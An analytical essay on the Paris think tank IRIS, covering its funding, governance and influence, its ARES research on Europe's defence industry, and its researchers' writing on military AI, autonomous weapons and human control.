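# IRIS, the Paris institute for international affairs, on AI, defence technology and geopolitics

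## How IRIS is organised, funded and heard

The Institut de relations internationales et stratégiques (IRIS) is a private, non-profit think tank in Paris that works on geopolitics, defence and international affairs. Pascal Boniface, who writes on strategic and nuclear questions, founded it in 1991 as what IRIS calls "a private initiative". It is legally an association under a French statute of 1901, so it has members and a board but no shareholders. IRIS opened a school, IRIS Sup', in 2002. The state recognised the institute as a public-interest body in 2009 and the school's courses in 2017. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the national business register, lists the association as active from June 1988, but IRIS dates its founding to 1991, the year its journal first came out.

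The institute divides its work into research, publishing, events and teaching. According to IRIS's *Rapport d'activités 2025*, its school trained about 560 students that year, 210 of them apprentices who split their time between an employer and the classroom. About 180 working professionals teach the courses. Students can take either of two master's-level qualifications, and one of the tracks covers defence, security and crisis management. IRIS says it is the only French think tank that combines a research centre with a degree-granting school.

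IRIS's main publication is *La Revue internationale et stratégique*, a quarterly journal with each issue built around a themed set of articles. *L'Année stratégique*, a yearbook of world affairs, began in 1985, before the institute was founded. Since 2019 IRIS has published *Le Déméter*, an annual volume on farming and food, for the Club Déméter, a network of agricultural and food companies.

IRIS has a fairly small staff, with an average of 57 employees in 2025, up from 48 the year before. Only about a dozen of them are permanent researchers. Around 70 associate researchers supply much of the remaining expertise.

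Two ideas recur in IRIS's defence work. Strategic autonomy is the ability of Europe, or of France, to act and equip itself without needing another power's consent. The European defence industrial base (EDTIB in English documents, BITDE in French ones) consists of the companies, skills and technologies in Europe that develop and make military equipment. DGRIS, the French armed forces ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy, is a regular client for IRIS's research on these subjects and also commissions work from other think tanks.

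### How a piece of research comes about

Ministries, agencies, companies and international organisations commission some of IRIS's research, and the institute puts together a team for each study from its staff and associates. The studies it finished in 2025 include ones on American strategies towards the European defence industrial base, Gulf sovereign wealth funds in the defence sector, and how Turkey finances and places its arms exports. The annual report lists these by title, mostly without the client's name. It gives more detail about IRIS's work for Expertise France, the state's technical-cooperation agency, which combined research and communications. IRIS researchers co-wrote the agency's white paper on the future of international cooperation, and the institute drew the ten maps and graphics. Videos and a social-media campaign accompanied the launch.

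Other research comes from observatories, the institute's name for standing research groups that each cover one theme. IRIS ran 14 in 2025, two of them under contract to DGRIS. One, the Defence and Climate Observatory, dates from December 2016. The other follows the security of energy and raw-material supplies, and IRIS has coordinated it since 2020 with Enerdata and Cassini under three-year contracts. Its team of about twenty researchers and professionals must deliver a study to the ministry every quarter, as well as seminars and maps. Their main task is to analyse the energy strategies of China, the United States and Russia, so the client has set the broad subject before they start writing. IRIS also contributes monitoring and maps to a DGRIS observatory on the Arctic, which is led by another French think tank, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique.

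IRIS runs the remaining twelve observatories on its own initiative. The one on the geopolitics of digital and emerging technologies, led by the researcher Camille Boulenguer, is mainly responsible for AI. In an April note, IRIS (2026) states that this observatory's purpose is to produce independent expertise on technologies such as AI, blockchains and quantum computers, and to help public decision-makers prepare for them.

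IRIS also publishes its researchers' commentary on current events, which no client has commissioned, on its site. Its *Publications* page marks each item as a note, an analysis or another type, and gives the programme, the date and the author's role. These labels are worth reading because staff directors and outside associates appear in the same list and typeface. IRIS says that its associates work with it under various statuses, which does not make clear who is paid for what.

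IRIS publishes far more short pieces than studies. It counts 613 written and audiovisual productions a year: about 30 strategic reports and studies, 146 items from its observatories and 437 electronic publications. An "IRIS" text found through a search engine is most likely a web commentary.

### The rule against an official position

IRIS's *Code of Ethics* states that the institute "does not adopt an official position." Each researcher may express any view, within the limits of French law, scientific principles and the intellectual rigour that the job demands. The annual report repeats this rule and adds that researchers alone are responsible for what they write and say.

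Taken literally, this means it is almost always a mistake to write "IRIS argues that...". One can instead cite a named person, writing on a given date in a commissioned study, a journal article or a web note. Jean-Pierre Maulny, who studies the arms industry, and Charles Thibout, who studies digital companies, start from different evidence and need not agree. If either is wrong, the error is his own, so the institute has nothing to retract.

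IRIS's managers still shape what it publishes by deciding whom to recruit, which observatories to open and which contracts to seek, so the rule does not make the institute neutral.

IRIS also declares in its charter that it takes no instruction or recommendation from any public or private institution. This is harder to apply to commissioned work, because a client who pays for a study of Turkish arms exports has chosen the question. At most, IRIS can keep its conclusions independent of the client, and outsiders can judge whether it has done so only when the study is public.

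### Where the money comes from

IRIS had a turnover of €6,172,618 in 2025, nearly 9% more than in 2024. Its *Rapport d'activités 2024* (2025) and *Rapport d'activités 2023* (2024) present earlier years' figures in the same form.

| Who paid | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | €4,202,338 (79%) | €4,431,263 (78%) | €5,198,880 (84%) |
| French administrations | €933,546 (18%) | €925,053 (16%) | €944,572 (15%) |
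| International organisations | €179,979 (3%) | €319,957 (6%) | €29,166 (0.5%) |
| Total | €5,315,863 | €5,676,273 | €6,172,618 |

The table sorts income by who paid it, regardless of what they were paying for. IRIS has 560 students, so the "private sector" heading presumably includes tuition fees and employers' payments for apprentices, not just corporate donations.

The audited accounts for 2023 break income down by type. Services brought in €3,454,653, or 65% of operating income, sponsorship €1,155,828 (22%), public grants €563,825 (11%) and membership fees €18,181. Services include both teaching and research contracts, so the accounts don't show the school's exact share. One clue is that IRIS held about €1.2 million in advance payments for degrees, courses and other services at the end of 2023, which suggests that the school bills in the autumn.

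The same accounts allow a rough estimate of how much French public bodies pay IRIS for research and other services. These bodies paid the institute €933,546 in 2023, a total that may include the public grants. Subtracting all the grants leaves about €370,000, so DGRIS and the other public clients bought between €370,000 and €933,546 of services, or 7% to 18% of the institute's income.

IRIS's contracts with European institutions in 2025 were worth more to it in access than in money. It held or shared framework contracts with the European Parliament, the Commission's defence-industry department and the European Defence Agency, the last for analysis of the European defence industrial base. Yet international organisations paid it only €29,166 that year, possibly because consortium partners do the invoicing or because there were few orders.

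IRIS operates on thin margins. In 2023 it made an operating loss of €92,218, which a research tax credit of €151,011 turned into a surplus of €31,919. The credit is a form of state support that does not appear in the turnover figures.

IRIS's funding, clients and board could raise doubts about the independence of its research. Sponsorship provided a fifth of its income in 2023, which the income statement records as a single sum. IRIS also coordinates the ARES Group, a network of European defence-industry specialists that carries out studies for defence ministries and arms companies, so it has some reason not to annoy those clients. Its board includes senior executives of the luxury group LVMH and the energy company Engie.

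IRIS replies by pointing to the charter and to outside scrutiny. Its *Activity Reports* page notes that the French Court of Auditors regularly audits the institute, that the Journal officiel publishes its accounts every year, and that it is on the EU Transparency Register. Audits can establish where money came from in aggregate, but not whether a paragraph in a particular study would have read differently for another client.

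A better argument for IRIS would be its mix of income, which I think is underrated in debates about think tanks. Because IRIS also runs a school, losing a ministry contract would hurt it but probably not close it. Ordinary membership also gives companies little leverage. They can join only as supporting members (IRIS, *Bulletin d’adhésion*, 2025), and all the subscriptions together would not pay one researcher's salary.

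The obvious comparison is with Ifri, the Institut français des relations internationales, which Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979 and still chairs. Ifri reports about thirty research fellows and operating revenues of €8 million, 83% of them private, almost the same private share as at IRIS. But Ifri, a foundation since 2022, relies largely on donors, and it had more than 90 companies as partners in 2026. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists over 130 events, 27 of which were meals or meetings for donors and partners. IRIS earns most of its money by selling courses and studies, so a critic would do better to look first at its customers, rather than at donors as with Ifri.

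### Who runs the institute

A board of 21 oversees IRIS. Its members include politicians, diplomats, business executives and writers, among them Alain Richard, a former defence minister. The chairman at the end of 2025 was Michel-Édouard Leclerc, head of the supermarket group E.Leclerc. His three-year term began in July 2023, so the post was due for renewal in the summer of 2026.

Boniface was director at the end of 2025, and IRIS still listed him in that post in June 2026, with Didier Billion and Maulny as his deputies. By November 2026 IRIS listed both deputies as scientific advisers instead on its *Administrative Team* page. Billion was in charge of the Middle East and North Africa programme, while Maulny stayed in his research field, in charge of the defence programme and the ARES Group. Because the top of the institute was changing in the second half of 2026, the names of the current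 director and chairman need checking.

### How widely IRIS is heard

IRIS counted 2,450 media appearances in print and online in 2025, 420 on radio and 210 on television. The print and online figure is generous because it includes opinion pieces, interviews, passing quotations and even news about the institute itself. These figures reflect how useful editors find the researchers, who are available and can explain a crisis quickly, but not whether their explanations are right.

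A good part of that audience follows Boniface himself. His YouTube channel, *Comprendre le monde*, had 471,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, while the largest of the institute's own social-media accounts had 133,500 followers. He also writes columns for *La Vanguardia* in Spain and *Al Ittihad* in the United Arab Emirates. Many people take his opinions to be those of IRIS, regardless of the charter.

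The institute's websites received a combined 7.7 million visits in 2025, up from 6.3 million in 2024. These totals count visits, not individual readers. Its events drew 15,235 people in 2025, including those who followed online, down from 16,785 in 2024, although the number of events rose from 62 to 68.

Rankings are now of little use in assessing IRIS. IRIS (2017) cited the University of Pennsylvania's 2016 index of think tanks, which ranked the institute 26th in the world on foreign policy and 17th on defence and national security. IRIS (2022) still cited a 29th place from a later edition. The index drew on the votes of peers and other insiders, so it measured reputation, and the 2016 rankings are ten years old.

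Parliamentary hearings are closer to policymaking. IRIS researchers gave evidence at eight in 2025, seven in the National Assembly and one in the Senate, on subjects ranging from the CFA franc to military transport across Europe. Two dealt with AI, and Thibout spoke at both, once on its use in foreign interference and once on its international stakes. Committees invite researchers whose views they think are worth hearing, but the number of hearings does not show whether they act on the advice.

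## Research on Europe's arms industry and new technologies

IRIS has two bodies that study weapons makers. The Defence, Strategy and Armament programme is an in-house team that follows French and European defence policy. The ARES Group (Armament Industry European Research Group), a network founded in 2016 and coordinated by IRIS, draws most of its specialists from other institutions. Maulny now heads both, although IRIS's autumn 2025 web page *The European Union's Role in Financing the Defence Industry* still listed Maxime Cordet as head of the programme.

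The programme produces notes, videos, training courses and events. In September 2025 it published notes by Julia Tomasso on low-cost military equipment and by Cordet on France's national strategic review. The commissioned studies of American strategies and Gulf funds cover similar subjects. The first examined who pursues these strategies, why, how and with what effect. IRIS's annual report does not include the findings of either study, so neither can support a claim about American or Gulf influence.

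IRIS's framework contracts with EU institutions only set the terms for any orders that follow. The European Parliament's contract is for expertise on security and defence, and the Commission's supports the work of its defence-industry department. In 2020 Maulny had already co-written a study for the Parliament on EU rules for arms procurement and transfers, which is cited in a September note (IRIS, 2026).

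### How the ARES Group works

ARES has 23 scientific advisers. Most work at think tanks, such as the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London and the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, and a few work at universities.

IRIS publishes this research as comments, policy papers and reports. Comments are short opinion pieces, such as *Which Type of Armament Cooperation Do We Want/Need?* (Marrone, 2026), on Italy. Policy papers are longer, and reports are full studies. IRIS states that two or more experts write each policy paper or report to bring in more than one perspective, but several recent policy papers have a single author.

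The ARES Group holds two seminars a year, in Brussels and Paris, which draw on its publications. IRIS's *Funding European Defence* (2026) reports on the October 2025 Brussels seminar, which covered what the EU should pay for and how. The group also held a round table in June 2026 at Eurosatory, the arms fair outside Paris. Its French web page, IRIS's *ARES Group*, lists EU institutions, ministries and companies among the clients for its studies, but does not name any specific client or study.

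AI comes up in ARES papers about satellites, drones and the companies that make them, but ARES does not treat it as a separate subject. The 17 policy papers on that page go back to 2016, and none has AI in its title.

### A European satellite-intelligence service

Geospatial intelligence is what analysts learn about places and movements, mainly from satellite images. In *Building a European Geospatial Intelligence Capability*, Mezzadri (2026) asks how Europe could produce enough of it without depending on the United States. Mezzadri, a former official of the European Commission and the European Defence Agency, inventories existing systems and then compares two scenarios.

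The inventory of available satellites is the most useful part. Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, makes its data free to everyone and collects images on a set schedule. That suits climate monitoring, but an army may need an image of a particular bridge the same afternoon and has to keep it secret. France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and others have military or dual-use satellites, or are buying them, often in parallel. NATO has no observation satellites of its own and is trying to pool those of its members. Commercial operators have good sensors, but European governments have no guaranteed priority in a crisis. Mezzadri points out that in Ukraine, knowledge of the battlefield has often depended on American intelligence and on companies whose services can change with a political or corporate decision.

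In her first scenario, the EU builds an Earth Observation Governmental Service under its 2028–2034 budget. The EU would own a limited set of satellites, and member states could voluntarily add some of their own while keeping control of them for sensitive missions. The Commission would own the programme and hold the budget. The EU's space agency would run the service, and the EU Satellite Centre, which answers to member states, would turn images into intelligence for users. The service would need rules, agreed in advance, on whose requests come first.

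Her second scenario is close to what happens now. Governments buy their own satellites and decide case by case what to share. Countries with satellites become "providers" and the rest "clients", and when several governments want the same satellite at once, they have to bargain. She concludes that Europe's main problem is governance, and that more public money without common rules could worsen the fragmentation. She ends with questions for governments, such as how much national control pooling must preserve, but clearly favours the first scenario.

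AI matters because a large satellite constellation collects more images than people can look at. Few European satellites can yet analyse images on board, and nobody has settled how to certify the algorithms for a military mission. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, has supported space surveillance projects for five years, and other European schemes have explored AI-assisted image analysis. Mezzadri complains that nothing connects the results into a working service. She argues that only action at EU scale could realistically deliver the whole chain, including links between satellites, secure cloud computing on the ground and in orbit, and military AI.

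This last claim is the weakest in the paper. Mezzadri does not estimate what the service would cost, and one of her footnotes contains evidence against the claim. Helsing, a German military-AI company, announced in 2025 that it would build a surveillance and targeting constellation with Norway's Kongsberg and two other firms by 2029. She does not expect the EU service to be fully operational before 2030. Space projects often run late, so the companies may not finish first, but their plan suggests that a few firms and willing governments could build much of the chain without waiting for the EU. The companies' plan would not help the smaller member states that have no satellites, which is the better argument for her proposal.

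### Where new defence companies set up

The second paper, *Between Legacy and Emergence* (Béraud Sudreau, Droff and colleagues, 2026), is more empirical. It examines whether new makers of drones, robots and small satellites appear in the same places as the old arms industry. If they do, governments can use their existing tools for supporting arms makers. If not, the money has to go to other places and probably through other channels.

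The paper draws on a list of 316 companies in Europe as of June 2025, compiled from trade-fair catalogues, company websites, the specialist press and investment databases. It analyses 183 of them in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which together account for an estimated 90% of European defence production. Companies that sell only the new kinds of equipment are usually classed as "new", while those that also sell tanks or fighter aircraft are classed as "historical". The paper maps company sites, so a firm from another European country with an office in Munich appears on the German map.

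Adding up its six national tables gives the following totals. A company present in several countries or markets counts more than once.

| Market | New companies | Historical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones (under 150 kg) | 52 | 59 |
| Small satellites and launchers | 49 | 21 |
| Naval drones | 44 | 37 |
| High-altitude platforms and airships | 10 | 4 |
| Tactical drones (over 150 kg) | 9 | 32 |
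| Ground robots | 9 | 30 |

Newcomers do best where they need little heavy equipment and can also sell to civilian customers. Older companies still dominate in large drones and ground robots, which require more capital and have fewer civilian buyers.

New defence companies' locations vary by country. In Germany, they cluster in Berlin and Munich, and almost none of the small-drone makers are in North Rhine-Westphalia, an old centre of the arms industry. Most new Italian firms are near the sites of the two national giants, Leonardo and Fincantieri. In France, new naval-drone companies cluster near the shipyards in Brittany and on the Mediterranean coast, but small-drone makers have spread across the south. The sample includes very few new Swedish companies. One makes underwater vehicles in an inland town with no naval tradition, which its founders chose for personal reasons.

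Béraud Sudreau and colleagues conclude from this that regional authorities should have a larger role in defence industrial policy, because they often know small firms better than a ministry does. They want the EU to coordinate its regional funds with its defence funds, and to involve the European Committee of the Regions in designing the defence funds. EU structural funds already put about €1 billion into 972 defence and dual-use projects between 2014 and 2020.

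The broad pattern is believable, but the individual numbers need some caution. The paper counts four new space companies in Paris and calls them almost half of the French newcomers in that market, but its own table lists thirteen. It compares maps by eye and does not test statistically whether new and old companies are closer together than chance would predict. Several explanations for a company's location are guesses, such as that an office in London or Stockholm is there for lobbying or representation. The recommendation also goes further than the data, because a map can show that newcomers settled near Bordeaux but not that regional policy brought them there or that more of it would bring others.

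### Who should pay for, buy and own the technology

ARES papers tend to start from the view that European governments spend a good deal on defence but spend it separately, so they duplicate some equipment and still depend on the United States for other things. The papers usually propose that the EU provide money and steady demand, with conditions that favour European suppliers. Mezzadri also proposes common ownership, at least of a core of satellites. Sylvie Matelly, who directs the Jacques Delors Institute in Paris, argued for a sovereign defence investment fund in a July 2025 ARES paper. Unlike a grant, such a fund could give public bodies a stake in companies.

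IRIS's *Extending Supply Chain Security in EU Defence Funding* (2026), an ARES paper from November, examines the "European preference" in two new EU instruments, the grants of the European Defence Industry Programme and the loans of the SAFE scheme. Both require a minimum share of the cost of components to be European, but neither requirement covers the raw materials inside a component. Europe depends almost entirely on other countries, above all China, for several of these materials. A manufacturer could therefore replace an American part with a European one that contains more Chinese material and still meet the rule. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium, the last two of which are used in semiconductors and infrared sensors. The paper finds that other EU measures make companies more aware of the problem but largely let them decide whether to check where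 their materials come from.

Researchers disagree about how concentrated the industry should be. Mezzadri hopes that a large EU programme would encourage consolidation, with countries specialising instead of copying one another. Béraud Sudreau and colleagues want public money to reach small companies in more regions. A policy could perhaps support both a few large prime contractors and many small suppliers, but a limited budget forces a choice. *Readiness 2030* (2026), IRIS's summary of the October 2026 seminar in Brussels, lists consolidation, competitiveness, strategic autonomy, efficient national spending and an even spread of industry across Europe as possible aims of a European defence market, and warns that they may contradict each other. It adds that building up the industry may even conflict with strengthening collective defence. The summary does not explain why, but one likely reason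 is timing, since an army that needs air defence next year may have to buy it abroad because a European factory would take longer to supply it.

Views also differ somewhat on how far autonomy should go. *Security of Supply and Interdependency* (Bellais and Fiott, 2026) pairs autonomy with "indispensability", which usually means making things that other countries cannot do without. Unlike the aim of making everything at home, this assumes that Europe will keep buying from others.

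The sharpest political dispute is over a single market for defence, in which companies could sell arms across the EU under common rules. An EU directive on defence procurement with a similar aim took effect in 2011, but member states, industry and the Commission all received it poorly, according to the English version of IRIS's September note (2026). The Commission opened a new consultation in January 2026 and planned to set out its strategy by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on strengthening defence single market* (2026). Matelly's own institute, the Jacques Delors Institute, supports opening the market. Its paper *For its defence, Europe needs an armament single market* argues that joint buying will not be enough while national border controls stop manufacturers from diversifying their suppliers.

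For IRIS's *The EU and the Internal Defence Market* (2026), ARES asked researchers around Europe for the views from nine capitals on an internal EU defence market. Some governments support the idea, some are sceptical and others are undecided. The sceptics worry about sovereignty, because procurement rules affect which weapons a country will depend on in a war. Officials in Brussels disagree about what to call the project. The paper is optimistic that compromise is possible, since some of the disagreements appear to rest on misunderstandings.

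This is limited but encouraging evidence that ARES has no party line. The group included national positions that do not fit the usual call for more integration, but the contributors were describing their governments' views, not debating each other. An earlier ARES series on the future of the industrial base, IRIS's *What Future European Defence and Technological Industrial Basis (EDTIB) Do We Want/Need?*, used the same country-by-country format, and its introduction treats differing national priorities mainly as a risk to cohesion. A sceptic might reply that buying American aircraft is sometimes a sensible choice for a country.

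### Industry on the steering board

Four of the seven members of the ARES steering board work for the arms industry. IRIS's *Composition of the Board* lists executives from Thales, the missile maker MBDA and the tank maker KNDS France, and the European affairs director of GICAT, the trade body for French land-defence companies. The other three are Maulny, who chairs the board, and researchers from think tanks in Berlin and London. The industry ties would matter much more if the board chose subjects or read drafts, but IRIS does not explain on the ARES pages whether it does either.

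The group's stated purpose raises a second doubt. One aim on the French page is to make the public and decision-makers aware of "le caractère stratégique de cette industrie" (the strategic character of this industry). The English page leaves that sentence out. A trade association could adopt the same aim, and that aim fits poorly with research that might find a given company or programme not to be strategic.

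Individual authors also have ties to the industry. Mezzadri advises defence, security and space organisations, and a European satellite service would bring contracts to companies in those fields. The biography in her paper mentions this work but doesn't name her clients. Gaspard Schnitzler, a former IRIS researcher who now works for the aircraft-engine and defence group Safran, is still on the list of scientific advisers. IRIS itself belonged to a consortium whose project on energy-efficient military camps the European Defence Fund selected in 2023, so it has a small interest of its own in the EU budgets its authors discuss.

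The policy papers by Mezzadri and by Béraud Sudreau and colleagues both carry a notice that the views are solely the authors' own. The notice establishes who is responsible for the text, but neither paper names a funder. The membership is better protection against papers that advertise for the companies on the board, because nearly all the advisers have other employers and would risk their reputations by writing them.

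Some of the papers also conflict with the interests of the board's companies. The November paper on raw materials exposes a gap in the rules that benefits manufacturers, and closing it would mean more checks and probably higher costs. The study of new companies recommends public support for firms that compete with Thales and KNDS, though established groups could share some of the benefit because they often partner with such firms or buy them.

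Any bias is probably in the choice of questions. ARES papers cover how Europe can finance, supply and organise its arms industry, and they differ on the means. They seldom consider whether a particular weapon is worth having, or whether a government would do better to buy it abroad. A board with an industry majority would welcome those questions least, but they also interest specialists in industrial policy less, so the titles alone cannot show that the board has kept them out.

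## Military AI and autonomous weapons

The French armed forces ministry has had an AI strategy for its combat units, administration and support services since 2019. In May 2024 it created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, to keep the technology under French control, according to the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. In December 2024 the foreign ministry explained France's position on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, in *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, a reply to the deputy Arnaud Le Gall. France would give up "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those that operate outside any form of human control. It would allow "partly autonomous" ones if states develop and use them in line with the laws of war. It wants both rules in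 a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

The convention's review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, ended without a decision to negotiate such a protocol. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any country can block them. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, traces the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly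 objected to those words and to "negotiate", and all of them had been removed by half past three.

IRIS researchers have written oddly little about military AI and autonomous weapons, given how closely the institute follows arms makers. The two main pieces are a 2024 note by Federico Santopinto, then in charge of IRIS's Europe programme, and a 2025 interview with Alain Filipowicz, an associate researcher. The notes and analyses that IRIS lists for 2025 include no title on either subject. The closest are Tomasso's note on low-cost equipment and Jean-Claude Allard's piece on the drones seen over Denmark that September.

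### Santopinto on control and decision

In *L'UE, l'intelligence artificielle militaire et les armes létales autonomes*, Santopinto (2024) says he thinks the EU will not restrict military AI as it has restricted civilian AI. The EU has no formal power over military AI, and its AI Act excludes defence because member states insisted. Several of them, including France, wanted looser rules in general and cited Europe's strategic autonomy. The EU can still influence autonomous weapons indirectly, chiefly through the principles it declares and the research it funds.

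Both depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Santopinto collected the American and EU definitions in this table, and the French one comes from the foreign ministry's 2024 answer.

| Who | What makes a weapon autonomous, or puts it off limits |
|---|---|
| US defence department | Once active, it selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator |
| European Parliament, 2018 | It lacks "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets |
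| European Defence Fund, 2021 | It offers no possibility of such control over strikes against people |
| France, 2024 | It operates outside any form of human control |

A drone that finds and attacks a target while a soldier watches on a screen, able to intervene, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the other definitions, its maker can argue that it isn't, because a human controls it.

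Santopinto bases his argument on this gap. He reasons that manufacturers could not build a machine that chooses to kill if a human had to *decide* to fire. If the rule required only human *control*, they could build the machine and add a means of supervision, though the supervisor might never do anything. A rule about control would therefore bind soldiers, who would have to switch the supervision on, but leave industry free to build such machines.

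Santopinto traces the confusion through the European Parliament's resolutions. In 2018 Parliament called for negotiations to ban weapons that attack without meaningful human control. In 2021 it called for a ban on "killer robots" but accepted lethal autonomous weapons as a last resort under strict human control, without explaining the difference between the two. Santopinto attributes this to compromise between strict and permissive members, and to a growing sense that armies would use AI anyway. In 2020 the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, had asked only for "sufficient" human supervision, which suggests to Santopinto that member states wanted something weaker still.

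Under the same wording, the European Defence Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over strikes on people. Santopinto reads this as allowing it to fund such weapons if a human supervises them. The fund's rules also exempt early warning and defensive countermeasures. He points out that an air-defence system can shoot down a crewed aircraft as well as a missile, and that Russia has reportedly fired S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. He found no evidence that EU money had paid for a lethal autonomous system, and claims only that the law would allow it if the Commission changed its mind.

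The funding argument is sound, and the word "possibility" in the fund's rules, which he passes over, makes it stronger. The rules require the "possibility" of control, so a company could perhaps satisfy them with a function that the user then leaves off. However, a court or an auditor might decide that a person who only watches does not exercise "meaningful" control.

His reading of the 2021 resolution is less secure. He says that one sentence shifts from human decision to human control, but the English text, which he quotes in a footnote, requires both, since the decision to kill "must always be made by human operators exercising meaningful control". Other passages he cites do support him.

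The distinction also matters less to how drones are built than he supposes. A drone that finds a target and waits for permission to fire already has most of the software it would need to fire by itself, and removing the wait may be a small change. A rule requiring a human decision would forbid one way of using the drone, but much of the technology would still exist.

Santopinto's argument about the EU also fits France. France's 2025 submission to the UN, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, recalls a declaration that 28 countries supported at the Paris AI summit, pledging not to let an autonomous weapon make life-or-death decisions while working completely outside human control. That wording does not rule out a weapon with a passive supervisor. The French navy calls this sort of supervision "man over the loop". Its *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025)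 uses the phrase for humans overseeing machines that are precise and autonomous enough to keep working independently. This describes automation in general and does not imply that the navy wants machines to choose whom to kill. The UN submission is stricter than the declaration because it says that a commander must be able to check what an AI system proposes and reject it.

### Filipowicz on AI as an aid to soldiers

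Filipowicz gave a broader and more optimistic view in IRIS's *What Role Is AI Likely to Play in the Future of Defence?*, published in June 2025 during the Paris Air Show. He describes three uses of AI in defence systems. It can turn raw images, sounds and vibrations into findings, such as what a sensor detected and when. Generative AI can speed up report drafting. AI can also combine many kinds of data to analyse an enemy's behaviour and forecast its next moves. He expects these uses to save time and reduce the mental load on soldiers, but he doesn't think they bring absolute superiority, which he treats as the old question of how evenly matched two forces are.

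He insists that humans "must remain in control at all times" and calls blind trust in AI suicidal. But in all three uses he lists, AI helps a person who then makes the decision. He leaves out weapons that pick their own targets, where the rule is hard to keep.

His evidence on escalation is the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine launches nuclear retaliation automatically and nobody can call it back. The example explains the danger but can't show how likely it is. The French submission to the UN is more useful because it describes effects in both directions. AI could catch a misclassified threat and prevent a false alarm, but it could also make attacks faster, larger and better coordinated, which would favour escalation. The government doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Much presumably depends on whether commanders use the time AI saves them to check its output or to strike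 sooner.

Filipowicz wants the EU to launch a large joint AI project, as it has for batteries and electronics. He thinks Europe should compete with the United States and China by making reliable systems whose results people can trace. He also wants more civilian firms to work in defence, because purely military equipment is not always profitable, but he warns them about industrial espionage. Reliability could sell, because an army needs to trust a targeting tool before using it. But he names no buyer who has preferred a European system for that reason, and in Ukraine low cost and speed have mattered a great deal.

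### The journal's armaments issue, and influence as a weapon

IRIS's journal covered weapons more broadly in late 2025, in an issue on armaments and "arsenalisation", the turning of non-military things into weapons. Louise Souverbie edited the issue, and Maulny wrote in it on disarmament. Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, a contributor from outside IRIS who is a philosopher of military ethics at the University of Namur in Belgium, wrote on dehumanised war. Le Monde later asked her whether strikes in Iran had opened an era of war run by AI. She began that interview, *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA* (Legros, 2026), with the lack of an agreed legal definition of autonomous weapons, a difficulty Santopinto had also met in Brussels.

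The article closest to AI, by Boulenguer, Guéneau and Prébot, covers Chinese strategies for influencing how people think and Taiwan's countermeasures. In its UN submission, the French government lists influence beside cyber-defence among the military uses of AI, and mentions a system for detecting deepfakes and false information aimed at the armed forces. It expects AI to help hostile states spread influence operations and discredit their opponents.

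The debate over human control has little to offer on this subject. A campaign of forged videos involves no strike for an operator to approve, and a person can order every step of it. If states do agree on an instrument in Geneva, it will probably not touch such campaigns, because the talks there concern lethal weapons. (Thibout's evidence to parliament on foreign interference belongs more to the politics of digital platforms.)

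### What recent wars show

Santopinto's best prediction is about systems that only advise. He wrote in 2024 that when AI gives a soldier very detailed and insistent options on a target, "aide à la décision" (decision support) can become "instigation", with the soldier dependent on the machine's judgement. French deputies debated the same problem at a foreign affairs committee meeting in July 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026). Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, cited an article by the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz on the Israeli army's target-designation programs as evidence that a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. This supports Santopinto, although we can learn little from a deputy's summary about how officers approved particular strikes.

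The evidence on weapons that attack by themselves is thinner. Pierre Pribetich, the Socialist deputy who presented a resolution in favour of a treaty, told the committee that the war in Ukraine had sped up the use of autonomous functions in drones, which are cheap and improve quickly. Michel Guiniot of the far-right Rassemblement national said that, according to the Ukrainian embassy, robots able to kill autonomously had been operating since 2024. Activists quoted by ABC News say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but that nobody has yet deployed them widely. These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that such weapons are in use, but still on a limited scale.

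The war in Ukraine also raises a problem that neither IRIS author addresses. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives armies a reason to let the drone finish an attack alone. Nobody can then supervise it, even passively. A government could still argue that the pilot exercised control by choosing the area and type of target before launch, and the French phrase "any form of human control" seems loose enough to allow that argument.

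De Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the centre on the geopolitics of technology at Ifri, the larger Paris institute, is more pessimistic than Filipowicz. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), she starts from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran and warns that humans may soon lose control of whole areas of military operations. She accepts that technology is changing the character of war, meaning how people fight it, and discusses whether it also changes war's nature. Filipowicz treats human control as a rule that armies must keep, while she thinks they may already be losing that control. Her position fits the concern about targeting programs better than his does, but the few known cases of drones striking independently do not establish a loss of control on the scale she fears.

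### Whether France can hold back while rivals do not

Bertrand Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, argued before the National Assembly's defence committee in January 2025 that France must prepare for opponents who adopt AI without necessarily asking themselves the same ethical questions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). This is a good reason to understand the technology and build defences against it, but a weaker reason to copy every weapon a rival makes, since France could answer autonomous drones with jammers or with air defences that fire at machines.

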